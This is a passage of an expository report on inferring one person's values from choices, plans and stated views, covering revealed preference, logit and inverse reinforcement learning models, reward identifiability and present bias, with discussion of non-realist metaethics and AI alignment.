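# Inferring one person's values from behaviour, speech and psychological models, and what the result means on non-realist views of ethics

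## What is being inferred, and why it matters if values are not objective

Value inference means trying to work out what a particular person values from their choices, their answers to questions, or a psychological model of how they decide. Economists do it when they use a shopper's purchases to estimate what that shopper would pay for. Doctors do it when they ask what an unconscious patient would have wanted, and machine-learning researchers do it when they build software to act on someone's behalf. All of them need assumptions that the evidence does not supply, such as what counts as a mistake, or which of a person's conflicting attitudes to treat as the person's own.

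The task also matters in metaethics, the branch of philosophy that asks what moral and evaluative claims are about and whether anything makes them true. Some philosophers hold that nothing is valuable independently of what people value. If they are right, an accurate account of a person's values may be the best available answer to what matters relative to that person, or it may fall short of that, depending on which of the person's attitudes it includes.

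### One record and three answers

Mara, an invented person, could watch a film or study on each of 20 evenings. She watched a film on 15 and studied on 5. A week before each evening, she had planned to study.

Mara favours films over studying by three to one if we go by her choices, but if we go by her plans, she always favours studying and something got in the way on 15 evenings. Suppose a friend asks her about it on a quiet morning, and she says that learning matters more to her than films, though a month without any films would be a poor one. Her answer fits neither her choices nor her plans, because it puts studying first and still keeps a place for films.

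Each kind of evidence has some merit. Mara gives up an evening when she makes a choice, but almost nothing when she makes a plan or a remark. Her plans are worth trusting partly because she makes them when she isn't tempted, but she isn't tired then either, and may forget how worn out she will be. If she does this regularly, choosing the film may be the better-informed decision. Her reply to the friend may be sincere, or it may reflect what she would like the friend to think of her.

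### Preferences, rewards and planners

A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another, whether shown in a choice or stated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) adds that a preference always belongs to someone and always involves a comparison. "Mara prefers the film" therefore makes a different claim from "the film is better" or "Mara likes films".

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that a higher number means more preferred. Economists once took utility to be a quantity of pleasure and derived preferences from it. In the early twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto reversed this, arguing that social scientists should confine themselves to rankings because nobody could measure pleasure accurately. In 1938 Paul Samuelson went further and proposed defining preference by choice, with no mention of mental states. If economists had accepted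 this definition, there would be little left to ask about Mara once we had the 15 and the 5. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists largely did not follow him, and most now treat preferences as psychological.

When choices form a sequence, researchers often use a reward function, the per-step version of a utility function. It scores each step by the situation s and the action a, and the utility of the whole sequence is the sum. For Mara's 20 evenings that gives

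U = R(s₁, a₁) + R(s₂, a₂) + … + R(s₂₀, a₂₀).

The form restricts what the function can represent. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that a reward of this kind cannot easily capture a wish that extends over time, such as the wish to keep a promise, unless the description of each situation already includes the relevant history. If an analyst describes Mara's situation only as "Tuesday, eight o'clock, at home", without including what she had decided earlier, no reward function can give her credit for sticking to that decision.

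Two more terms come from Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. A policy, π, is the full pattern of what a person does in each situation. A planner, p, is the process, including its biases, that turns the person's reward function, R, into that policy, so that p(R) = π. Mara's 20 evenings are a sample from her policy and don't show, for example, what she would do on the night before an exam. Even her complete policy would fit more than one explanation. She might rank films first and act accordingly, or she might rank studying first but have a planner that leads her to do whatever is most tempting at eight o'clock. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that observation cannot determine which explanation is right without a further assumption about the reward function or the planner.

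Values are what a person cares about for its own sake and would endorse on reflection. The formalism does not guarantee that R represents values in this sense. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues complain that researchers use "reward" to mean the intrinsic desirability of a state, a biological signal that drives learning, and a device for specifying a goal. Philosophers of action have worked most closely on which wants count as values, a question older than the formalism.

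### Wanting and valuing

Harry Frankfurt gave one influential answer in his 1971 essay "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person", reprinted in Gary Watson's *Free Will* (1982). A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a second-order desire is a desire to have, or to lack, some desire. Frankfurt calls the desire that actually moves a person to act the person's will, and he calls wanting a particular desire to be one's will a second-order volition. Some second-order desires are not volitions, as when a doctor who treats addicts wants to feel a craving for the drug, so as to understand his patients, but doesn't want the craving to lead him to take it.

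Frankfurt then compares two addicts with the same physical condition. One hates his addiction and fights the craving, but always gives in. The other has the same craving, and perhaps also some desire to abstain, but does not care which desire he acts on. Frankfurt calls the second man a "wanton". Both men take the drug, so we could not distinguish them by their drug-taking alone.

Another of Frankfurt's cases, close to Mara's, is a man who wants to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work. Frankfurt argues that this man must already have the desire to concentrate, and that the only open question is whether it prevails. If Mara is like him, then on 15 evenings she had a will she did not want. If she is instead a wanton about her evenings, she does not object to being moved by her desire to watch films. Her plans favour the first reading but do not establish it, because a plan to study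 is about an action and may involve no wish about her own desires.

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, objected that second-order volitions are just more desires. Adding them to a conflict adds competing desires without giving any of them authority, and a person could be as indifferent to their second-order desires as the wanton is to his cravings. Frankfurt had already argued that a person can end the regress of higher-order desires by identifying "decisively" with one desire. Watson thought this arbitrary because it amounts to refusing to let the question come up again. Frankfurt's own text gives the objection some support, since he allows in a footnote that people may form second-order volitions capriciously, and that these express evaluations only in the sense that they are preferences.

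Watson looked instead at where a want comes from. Some wants arise from a judgement that their object is worthwhile. Others, such as hunger and rage, arise and persist whatever the person judges. His example is a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. The player gives the injury no value at all, rather than a small value that other considerations outweigh. More commonly, a person values something but wants it more strongly than they value it, which may be Mara's situation with films. Watson therefore separates a person's valuational system, which produces judgements about what to do all things considered, from their motivational system, which moves them to act. For Watson, a person's values are the ends and principles they would articulate, "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment", as defining a good and defensible life.

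On this account, Mara's reply to her friend is more likely to express her values than how she spends her evenings. But Watson also says that valuing something partly means wanting it, and that wanting it means being disposed to pursue it, so he admits that valuing is hard to distinguish from merely wanting in behavioural terms. Behaviour is still relevant, because a supposed value that never inclined anyone to act would not be a value. Mara's five evenings of study are therefore evidence that she cares about learning, and a record of 20 films would have weakened her claim that she does.

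Mara's answer may also depend on when she is asked. A desire can colour a person's judgement for as long as it lasts, so she might sincerely say at eight o'clock that the film is the better use of her evening and regret it by breakfast. Upbringing can cause similar confusion. Watson describes people who feel guilty at the thought of divorce and express that guilt in the language of values, though they see no justification for staying married. If Mara's parents always expected her to study, her plans might have a similar source. Watson also notes that some activities, such as dining, have value for us only when we have an appetite for them. A film may be well worth watching when Mara is in the mood for one, but she could easily overlook that mood when planning a week ahead.

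Frankfurt's theory has a further gap. Someone raised under thorough indoctrination could have higher-order attitudes in perfect harmony with their actions, and the theory does not explain what would be wrong. Watson reprinted both essays in *Free Will*, and in a footnote to the introduction he grants that the point applies equally to his own theory.

### What a preference leaves out

The difference between wanting and valuing has come up again in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act according to human values. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, annotated 94 papers on the subject and found that most never define values and use preferences as a stand-in. Their first draft of the scoring sheet had no question about whether a paper defines values, because they assumed that all of them would. The sample somewhat favours this result because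 it started from four much-cited works, most of them about training models on human comparisons. The count therefore describes that tradition better than it describes research on values at large.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that the substitution loses the content of values. In the mathematics, a preference is only an ordering of two options, which can be read as a disposition to choose, a liking, or an all-things-considered judgement. Mara is disposed to choose the film but judges that she should study, so "Mara prefers the film" is true if it describes her disposition and false if it describes her judgement. The notation does not show which is meant.

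An ordering also leaves out the reasons behind it. People usually evaluate things using what philosophers call thick concepts, such as honesty, beauty or health, which both describe and assess a thing. If we know that Mara cares about becoming good at something difficult, we can make a fair guess at what she would think of an evening class, or of a documentary on her subject. Knowing only that she ranks studying above films helps little with either. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) add in *Full-Stack Alignment* that the same ordering can come from very different sources. For example, a person who puts career before relationships may be ambitious, or may be giving in to social pressure.

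Defenders of preferences have tried to answer this objection by discarding choices made under addiction, asking what the person would prefer with full information, or adding meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences. Edelman and colleagues reply that each repair depends on a judgement from outside the theory, because nothing in a preference ordering determines which conditions disqualify a choice or what full information includes. That seems correct, but the problem is not limited to preferences. Someone who listened to Mara and wrote down her values in words would also have to decide which of her remarks to take seriously. Edelman and colleagues recommend replacing preferences with structured "thick models of value", but they describe these models as still mostly theoretical. Their argument shows that preferences are not values, though preferences may still be good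 evidence of values.

A separate objection is that people may not always be able to compare their options. A utility function requires completeness, which means that for any options A and B, the person prefers A, prefers B, or is indifferent. Value pluralists, who think there are several basic goods, doubt that this always holds. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who must either stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or emigrate to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may be unable to rank the two and yet not be indifferent. If they were indifferent, a slightly higher salary abroad would settle the matter in favour of leaving. If the higher salary leaves them just as stuck, they were not indifferent, and their ranking has a gap. No utility function can represent this gap, because it gives each option a number, and any two numbers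 are either equal or one is larger.

Only some cases of "I can't say" are gaps of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes cases where a ranking exists but the person has yet to discover it, cases where the person could settle the matter in more than one way, and cases where nothing would settle it. Mara's choices are poor evidence of which case applies to her, since she has to do something every evening. She might have watched 15 films and studied on 5 evenings because she moderately prefers films and chooses with some randomness, or because she has never managed to weigh the two goods against each other. For this reason, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling a decision in stages: the person evaluates the options under each concept separately, trades off the evaluations as far as they can, and then acts. A single utility function may still be a usable approximation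 when people make these trade-offs readily.

### If nothing is valuable independently of what people value

Non-realism is the family of views on which no moral or evaluative facts hold independently of anyone's attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* illustrates this dependence with a diamond whose $1,000 value depends on what people think, but which would be carbon even if everyone believed otherwise. Four kinds of non-realist will be relevant later in this report.

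- Error theorists hold that evaluative claims aim at truth and fail, because the world contains nothing of the sort that would make them true.
- Expressivists hold that a person who calls stealing wrong expresses an attitude towards stealing and does not describe a fact about it.
- Subjectivists hold that such a person reports an attitude of their own, so that the claim is true if they have it.
- Constructivists hold that there are evaluative truths, and that these follow from the standpoint of people who already value things, or from a procedure for settling what to value.

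The encyclopedia discusses morality, but each view extends to claims that are hardly moral, such as "Mara would do better to study". Non-realism also allows for knowledge. A dealer can know what a diamond is worth, and a subjectivist can likewise know that something is good, in the subjectivist's sense.

Non-realists have a motive to study people's attitudes, because those attitudes exist even if no value is independent of them. That Mara values learning is a psychological fact, which even an error theorist, who denies that learning is good, can accept. On views that accept evaluative facts but take them to depend on attitudes or practices, what Mara has reason to do depends on desires, values and practices, including her own, so anyone who wants to know her reasons must find out what those are. Mistaking Mara's cravings for her values is also a more serious error for a non-realist. A realist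 can in principle discover the mistake by considering what is in fact worth doing, whereas a non-realist can correct one of Mara's attitudes only by appeal to other attitudes, hers or someone else's.

Realists can use the same methods for other reasons. They may think that people's beliefs about value tend to track the truth, or that respecting Mara requires considering her own view of her life. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, observes that whichever side is right in metaethics, a designer can in practice align a machine only with some set of beliefs about value, never with value itself. That is true of how the inference proceeds, but realists and non-realists can still disagree about what the result is worth.

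Whoever undertakes the work faces the same tasks, in roughly this order:

1. Choose the target. Gabriel distinguishes a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values, and an assistant that served Mara's revealed preferences would queue up another film.
2. Gather data, which may be her choices, her answers or measurements of her mind.
3. Model her errors, including forgetfulness, temptation and false beliefs about what an evening of study would achieve.
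4. Check what the data can settle, since more evenings of the same kind may never separate a love of films from a weakness for them.
5. Correct the result, if the aim is what she would value on reflection and not what she values tonight.
6. Combine it with the values of other people, such as a flatmate who needs the room quiet.
7. Interpret it, by asking what a finished account of Mara's values would give her, or anyone else, reason to do.

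## Estimating values from choices

To infer a utility function from Mara's 20 evenings, an analyst has to assume something about how she chooses. The simplest assumption is that she always takes the option she ranks highest, and economists can test whether a set of choices fits it before they infer anything else. If the analyst also allows for random error, they can infer how strongly Mara favours an option as well as which one. If tonight's choice affects what she can do tomorrow, the analyst also needs a model of how she looks ahead. Each added assumption lets the analyst infer more from the same choices, but the extra conclusions depend on that assumption being right.

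### Testing choices for consistency

Samuelson's proposal to define preference by choice led to a method called revealed preference. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have bought another for the same money or less, economists infer that she likes the first at least as much as the second. If the second was strictly cheaper, they infer that she strictly prefers the first, since she could have bought the second and spent the change on more of something.

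Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, set out the standard test of whether such inferences contradict each other. Write x R y if the shopper bought basket x when y cost no more, and x P y if y cost strictly less. Her purchases satisfy the generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, if they contain no cycle of the form

x₁ R x₂ R … R xₙ, with xₙ P x₁.

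Anyone who maximises a utility function that rises with quantity satisfies GARP, because a cycle would require the utility of x₁ to be greater than itself. Sydney Afriat proved the converse in 1967. If a finite set of purchases contains no such cycle, some continuous and increasing utility function makes every purchase the best one the shopper could afford.

Two purchases are enough for a violation. A buyer faces prices of 1 and 2 for two goods and pays 5 for the basket (1, 2), which is one unit of the first good and two of the second. She could have had (2, 1) for 4. Later the prices are 2 and 1, and she pays 5 for (2, 1) when (1, 2) would have cost 4. On each occasion she turns down for 4 the basket she buys for 5 on the other.

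Afriat's theorem also reduces the test to arithmetic. The purchases are consistent if and only if we can find a utility number u for each purchase, and a positive number λ for the worth of money at the time, such that for every pair of purchases s and t

uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ × (cost of basket s at the prices of t − cost of basket t at those prices).

For the buyer above, this requires u₂ ≤ u₁ − λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − λ₂. Adding these inequalities gives 0 ≤ −λ₁ − λ₂, which is impossible when both λs are positive.

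Few real shoppers are fully consistent, so Afriat also proposed a measure of how far someone falls short. We shrink each budget to a fraction e of what she spent, and count another basket as affordable only if it fits the smaller budget. *Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2019) defines the efficiency index as the supremum of the values of e at which the choices no longer conflict. In the example, the rejected basket cost 4 out of 5. The choices conflict at any e above 0.8, because the rejected basket still costs strictly less than the reduced budget, and at exactly 0.8 both comparisons become ties. The index is therefore 0.8. We can read this as meaning that her purchases make sense if she was willing to waste up to a fifth of her money.

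The index can equal 1 even when GARP fails, as *Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out, if one of the comparisons holds with exact equality. For example, a buyer might choose (1, 3) at prices (1, 1), when (2, 2) costs the same, and then choose (2, 2) at prices (2, 1), when it costs 6 and (1, 3) costs 5. Her choices conflict, but the slightest reduction in her budgets removes the tie and therefore the conflict.

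Passing the test may show little. Dziewulski and colleagues note that a constant utility function, on which the shopper is indifferent between everything, fits any purchases. The test can rule purchases out only because economists assume that people prefer more to less. Even then, a person can pass because no budget ever covered two of the baskets she bought. If the buyer had taken (2, 1) at prices (1, 2), and (1, 2) at prices (2, 1), she would have spent 4 each time, when the other basket cost 5. These purchases are consistent, but they don't tell us which of the two baskets she prefers.

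A person can also fail the test without making a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dinner guest, Erna, who declines an apple because it is the last piece of fruit in the basket, but would have taken it if there had also been an orange. Another guest stays for tea when the alternative is going home, but leaves when the host offers a choice of tea or cocaine. Both guests break the usual axioms but behave sensibly, because the set of options affects what each option means. An analyst can restore consistency by describing Erna's option as "the last apple". But if any difference between two occasions could count as a difference between the options, no choices would ever conflict, so someone has to decide which differences matter to Erna.

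Mara's evenings have no prices, but a similar axiom applies to plain choices. If she picks the film when she could study, she should never pick studying and reject the film when both are available. Her choices break this rule. The simplest way to build a preference from choices is to count an option as at least as good as any alternative it was ever chosen over. This makes her indifferent between films and studying, and it would give the same answer if she had watched 19 films or 10. To use the fact that she watched 15, we need an assumption about why she sometimes chose differently.

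### Allowing for random error

Under noisy rationality, a person chooses better options more often but not always. The usual version is the logit formula. For Mara it gives

P(film) = exp(β u(film)) / [exp(β u(film)) + exp(β u(study))],

where u is utility and β is her consistency. At β = 0 she might as well toss a coin, and as β grows she takes the better option almost every time.

To fit the formula, we look for the value of P(film) that makes her record most probable. If the evenings are independent, 15 films and 5 evenings of study in a given order have probability P¹⁵(1 − P)⁵, which is largest at P = 0.75. Rearranging the formula then gives

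β [u(film) − u(study)] = ln(15/5) = 1.10.

The estimate favours the film, but 1.10 is the product of the utility difference and Mara's consistency. A difference of 1.10 at consistency 1 fits the record exactly as well as a difference of 0.55 at consistency 2, and a thousand more evenings with the same ratio of choices would not distinguish them. Mara may have a strong preference that she acts on erratically or a mild one that she acts on reliably. The data also can't determine the level of utility, since adding 100 to the utility of both options leaves the predicted choices unchanged.

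We can avoid the problem of scale by measuring one thing Mara wants against another. Suppose she had paid varying amounts to rent the films, and the fitted advantage was 1.10 for a free film and fell by 0.20 with each pound of rent. She would then be indifferent at 1.10/0.20 = £5.50. Doubling β doubles both numbers and leaves the £5.50 unchanged. For this reason economists usually report ratios, such as the money value of an hour of travel time, and so do researchers who run choice experiments with patients. Ratios still don't put different people on a common scale. If Mara's flatmate values a quiet evening at £10, we can't tell whether the flatmate wants that evening more than Mara wants the film, because a pound may matter more to one than to the other.

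Twenty choices also leave a wide margin of error. The standard error of the estimate is √(1/15 + 1/5) = 0.52, so a 95% interval runs from about 0.09 to 2.11. Mara's long-run share of films could plausibly lie between 52% and 89%. Even this range is too narrow if her evenings are not independent. If a cold kept her on the sofa for a week, she might watch seven films, but we would learn little more from them than from one.

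The formula does not specify where the randomness comes from. On one view, Mara prefers films and chose studying by mistake on five evenings. Economists more often follow Daniel McFadden's random-utility model of the 1970s, in which the chooser makes no mistakes. Each option's utility has a part that the analyst can predict and a part that only the chooser knows about, such as a headache or a dull film listing. On this model, studying was the better option on those five evenings, for reasons the analyst did not record. If the hidden parts are independent and follow a Gumbel (type I extreme value) distribution, the choice probabilities take exactly the logit form, so the estimate is 1.10 on either view.

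### Choices that affect later choices

So far each evening has stood alone. In fact an evening of study may leave Mara better prepared, more tired, or both, and she may choose with that in mind. Models of such sequences describe her situation each evening as a state s, which might include how far she has got with the course and how many days remain before the exam. Each action a brings an immediate reward R(s, a) and leads to a new state s′ with probability Pr(s′ | s, a). A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much tomorrow's reward counts today. The value V of a state, for someone who chooses as well as possible, satisfies the Bellman equation:

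V(s) = maxₐ [R(s, a) + γ Σ Pr(s′ | s, a) V(s′)],

where the sum runs over the states that could follow. In words, a situation is worth the reward of the best action now plus the discounted value of wherever that action is likely to lead.

The equation takes us from rewards to behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys two research traditions that infer rewards from behaviour. Economists use the rewards to help predict how people would respond to something new. For instance, Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, and the tax has varied too little for past behaviour to show what a lower one would do. Gillingham and colleagues estimated what Danish car owners want, then calculated what they would buy under other tax rates. Computer scientists mostly want a machine to learn a task, such as driving, whose reward is hard to write down.

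Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning to computer science in 2000. The task is to find a reward function that makes someone's behaviour optimal, given a model of their environment. Too many reward functions always meet this condition. A reward of zero everywhere makes all behaviour optimal, just as a constant utility function fits any purchases. Ng and Russell therefore proposed choosing a reward under which the observed behaviour beats every alternative by as wide a margin as possible. Ziebart and colleagues objected in 2010 that this treats the person's behaviour as clearly better than the alternatives, when real behaviour is noisy and sometimes poor. Mara does different things in what looks like the same situation, so her record contains no single pattern that could beat the alternatives.

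In Ziebart's own method, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, the analyst first chooses features of behaviour to count, such as evenings with a film. Many policies would, on average, produce the same counts as the record, including one that schedules 15 films followed by 5 evenings of study. The analyst picks the policy with the highest entropy, meaning the most random one, to avoid attributing to the person any pattern that the counts do not require. For Mara, that policy is to watch a film with probability 0.75 every evening, whatever she did the night before. The method also produces a reward weight for each feature, and the weight on films is 1.10, as in the logit fit. The 2008 version measured the randomness of whole sequences, including the part due to chance events in the world, which made people look fonder of risk than they were in uncertain environments. The 2010 version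 corrected this by counting only the randomness in the person's own choices.

John Rust had reached the same equations from economics in the 1980s, through what economists call dynamic discrete choice. He extended McFadden's model to a person who plans ahead. On each occasion she sees hidden influences on the reward of each action, and chooses the best action given what she sees. If those influences are independent over time and follow the Gumbel distribution, then, with their scale set to 1,

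Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ Pr(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = ln Σ exp Q(s, a)

π(a | s) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, a′).

Q is the value of taking an action and choosing well afterwards, and π is the probability the analyst should assign to each action. Unlike the Bellman equation, this uses the logarithm of a sum instead of the maximum. For a single evening on which a film is worth 1.10 to Mara and studying 0, the log-sum is ln(3 + 1) = 1.39. This is more than the film alone is worth because she can still study when something unrecorded makes studying the better choice.

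Rawat and Rust show that solving Ziebart's entropy problem yields these same equations. Rust founded one of the two traditions, so he is not neutral, but the result is algebra, and *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026) finds the same recursion in models of how people choose routes. Rust interprets the randomness as things the person knew and the analyst did not. In the entropy version, it is as if she valued variety in her own behaviour for its own sake, and Rawat and Rust say it is unclear why anyone should. We can say that Mara chose well on all 20 evenings only on Rust's reading, and we cannot tell from the fit whether that reading is right.

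The largest published application is in Google Maps. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023) treated the world's roads as a network of 200 million states and estimated what travellers trade off when they pick a route. According to Rawat and Rust, the model had 360 million parameters, estimated from 110 million trips. It exactly matched the route taken on 49.6% of driving trips, compared with 42.8% for a rule that used predicted travel time plus hand-set penalties, a relative gain of 15.9%. For two-wheelers, for which Barnes and colleagues lacked worldwide data, the relative gain was 24.1%.

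These are real improvements in prediction, though half of the driving routes still did not match. They are weaker evidence about what travellers value, because a model can reproduce people's paths without recovering their preferences, as Tran and colleagues stress. The travellers also had the app's navigation running, so some may have taken a road because the app suggested it.

### What unlimited data would leave open

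If Mara chose as these models assume and we could watch her for ever, we would learn her exact probability of each action in each state, but still not her rewards. In a state with two actions, the probabilities give us one number, the difference between the two values of Q, but there are two rewards to find. We are one number short in every state. The table lists what this leaves undetermined, along with the scale and the discount factor.

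| What stays open | Harmless for | Matters for | What can fix it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale: multiplying all rewards and the noise by the same number | Ranking or trading off one person's options | Comparing strength of preference between people | Setting the noise to 1, or measuring in money or time |
| Constant: adding the same amount to every step | Sequences of fixed length | Sequences that a choice can end, where a bonus per step would favour long routes | Setting the reward of a final state, such as having arrived, to zero |
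| Shaping: moving reward between an action and the situation it leads to | Comparing plans in an unchanged environment | Predicting behaviour after a change, or saying what someone values for its own sake | An action of known reward in each state, or choices in a second environment |
| Discount factor: how much the future counts | Predicting more of the same behaviour | Predicting behaviour when consequences come sooner or later | An assumed value, or situations known to differ only in what follows |

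Shaping is the most serious of these for anyone who wants to know a person's values. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, give a simple case of the ambiguity: someone who moves from A to B may like B, or may dislike A. In general, take any function h of the state and replace the reward R with

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ Pr(s′ | s, a) h(s′) − h(s).

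R′ adds a discounted h when the person enters a state and subtracts h when they leave it. Over a long sequence, these additions and subtractions cancel except for a term for the starting state, which no choice can affect, so R and R′ lead to identical behaviour.

The two rewards can support opposite claims about Mara. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the noise scale is 1. Under one reward, a film is worth 1.10 to her every evening and studying is worth 0. Under the other, studying is worth 1.80 and a film 1.10, but studying leaves her so tired that whatever she does the next evening is worth 2 less. Discounted to the evening before, this loss is 0.9 × 2 = 1.80, which exactly cancels the value of studying. Under both rewards, she therefore watches films 75% of the time.

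Now suppose her mornings become free, and she can sleep off an evening of study completely. If films are simply more rewarding to her, she will still watch them 75% of the time. If she was avoiding the tiredness, studying now has an advantage of 0.70, and she will study on 67% of evenings. The two accounts attribute different values to her but fit her past choices equally well, so observing more evenings under her old timetable could not show which is right.

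For some purposes we don't need to choose between the accounts. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that, if the environment and discount factor stay the same, every reward in the family gives the same difference in value between any two policies. A friend who only wanted to know whether Mara would be better off with a fixed rota of three films a week could use either account, provided Mara still had her early mornings.

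For other purposes the analyst has to add a normalisation, a condition that picks out one reward from the family. Economists usually set the reward of one action to zero in every state, as Rust did in his model of when to replace an engine. If we did this with Mara's films, we would get the account in which she finds films more rewarding, because in the other account the reward of a film depends on whether she studied the night before. Our normalisation, rather than her choices, would then have decided between the two accounts. Rawat and Rust warn that a model with the wrong normalisation can fit the choices perfectly and still give false rewards. Normalisation works better when we have independent grounds for knowing one action's reward. In a study of people reading serial fiction, Lee and colleagues set the reward of giving up on a story to zero, which is plausible since a reader who stops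 gets nothing more from it.

Other conditions include making the rewards in each state sum to zero, or fixing their average from separate data, for example on how patients fare under standard care. Shehab and colleagues, who allow rewards to change over time, look for the reward that changes least often, or that depends on the fewest features. Both are reasonable ways to keep an account simple, but a person's values need not be simple. New evidence is better than these assumptions where we can get it. According to Rawat and Rust, Cao and colleagues proved that watching someone in two environments is enough to fix the rewards up to a constant, if actions lead to sufficiently different results in the two. Observing Mara for a few weeks with her mornings free would therefore do more to settle her case than observing her for years on the same timetable.

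The discount factor is just as hard to recover. If the reward of each action is the logarithm of its probability, a film is worth ln 0.75 = −0.29 to Mara and studying is worth ln 0.25 = −1.39. The value of every state is then ln(0.75 + 0.25) = 0, so future states don't affect her choice and the model fits perfectly at any discount factor. Mara might therefore care a lot about her exam but very little about next month, or she might look far ahead and not mind whether she passes.

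The same method can fit a reward to any pattern of behaviour that gives every action some chance, even a badly mistaken one. So, unlike Afriat's test, an unrestricted model of this kind can never show that someone is irrational. If Mara has a systematic weakness for whatever is on television at eight o'clock, that weakness will appear in the model as one of her values. With good assumptions, though, these models can predict well. Rawat and Rust cite work by Todd and Wolpin, who estimated a model on the control group of a field experiment and correctly predicted how the treated group would change its behaviour. Correctly predicting new behaviour supports a particular reward over its rivals, which a good fit to the original data cannot do.

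### Working with one person's choices

The methods differ in how well they work with as few observations as Mara's 20 evenings. Revealed preference suits a single person because it tests each shopper's purchases separately and assumes nothing about the form of the errors. However, it needs prices that vary enough to make the choices informative, and it ranks options without measuring how strongly the person prefers one to another. The logit model suits repeated choices of one kind, if the analyst needs only a few numbers. Twenty evenings are enough to estimate Mara's overall leaning within a wide margin, but not to estimate how it varies with her mood, the weather and the time of year as well.

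Sequence models need far more data. Five levels of tiredness and four stages before the exam would give 20 states, with an average of one evening in each. In a state with one evening, Mara's observed share of films is either 0% or 100%, so the logit estimate is infinite. The analyst has to assume that a few features account for the rewards in every state, or start from a prior, an initial judgement of which rewards are likely. Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian version of inverse reinforcement learning (2007) starts from a prior and returns a range of rewards with a probability for each, which represents the uncertainty in a short record better than a single best guess.

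Other people are a natural source for the prior. Suppose that, among students like Mara, the utility difference between films and studying averages 0, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Weighting that average and her own estimate of 1.10 by their precision gives a combined estimate of 0.53, or films on 63% of evenings, and reduces the standard error from 0.52 to 0.36. The combined estimate is probably closer to the truth if her 15 films were partly luck, but it makes her seem more typical than she is if she is unusually fond of films. The prior has the most influence when a person has few recorded choices, so the estimate is most distorted for people who also have unusual values.

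Treating everyone as the same person causes greater distortion. Suppose half the members of a group study on 90% of evenings and the other half on 10%. The pooled estimate of the utility difference between studying and not studying is zero, which is wrong for every member. The group will also seem to have a strong habit. Among those who studied last night, 82% will study tonight, compared with 18% of the rest, although no individual's choice depends on the night before. A sequence model fitted to the group could explain this only by adding a reward for repeating the previous night's choice, which no one in the group receives. Assuming a common β causes a similar error when people differ in consistency, because the analyst will conclude that people who choose erratically care less.

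The Google Maps model has a similar problem because Barnes and colleagues removed users' identities from the trips and estimated a separate reward for each region. The model therefore describes the trade-offs of a region's drivers as a group, not those of any one driver. This is enough to suggest a good route to a stranger. To separate a person's habits from their type, an analyst needs repeated choices by the same people and a model that allows each person to have different rewards.

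## Separating values from mistakes and false beliefs

The methods described so far allow for random mistakes, but would count a systematic weakness for films at eight o'clock as one of Mara's values. The analyst can correct this by including the weakness in the model and estimating it together with her values, which can reverse the conclusion about what she values. But the analyst then needs a premise about which of her habits are weaknesses, and cannot get one from her behaviour alone.

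### Estimating a bias together with the values

People often rank two options one way in advance and the other way when the time comes. A common model of this is hyperbolic discounting, in which a person divides the value of an outcome by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k is how steeply they discount. Suppose Mara's k is 1 per day. A film is worth 5 to her, on the night she watches it. An evening of study is worth 12, but the benefit comes three days later, in class.

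At eight o'clock the film counts for 5 and studying for 12/(1 + 3) = 3, so she watches the film. Six days earlier, the film counted for 5/(1 + 6) = 0.71 and studying for 12/(1 + 9) = 1.2, so she planned to study. The same values explain both her plan and her lapse, and they make studying worth more than twice as much as a film, although the same record had earlier suggested that she favoured films.

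The discount factor γ in the sequence models can't produce this reversal, because making the decision six days earlier would multiply both values by γ⁶ and leave their order unchanged. Under the hyperbolic rule, the same shift divides the film's value by 7 but the value of studying by only 2.5.

The result doesn't depend on the exact figures. Let a film be worth F and an evening of study S. Ignoring random error, Mara watches the film on the night but plans a week ahead to study if

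F × (1 + 10k)/(1 + 7k) < S < F × (1 + 3k).

The lower limit is above F for any positive k, so a reversal of this kind always puts studying ahead. With k = 1, studying is worth between 1.4 and 4 times as much as a film. This result assumes that Mara's values are the numbers before discounting. Someone who thought that a pleasure matters more because it is close at hand would reject that assumption, even if they accepted all the arithmetic.

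Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, turned this idea into a general method. Their simulated agents walk around a small grid of streets looking for somewhere to eat. They choose by the logit formula, with α for consistency and with utility replaced by an expected utility, EU, that discounts later rewards:

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + the expected value of EU(s′, a′, d + 1).

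The agent has to predict its own next action a′ to work out EU. A "Naive" agent predicts that it will later discount as it does now. A "Sophisticated" agent knows that when it acts, the delay will be zero and temptation at its strongest. In one example, Alice, who is Naive, takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and eats there instead. Beth, who is Sophisticated and has similar preferences, takes a longer route to avoid the shop.

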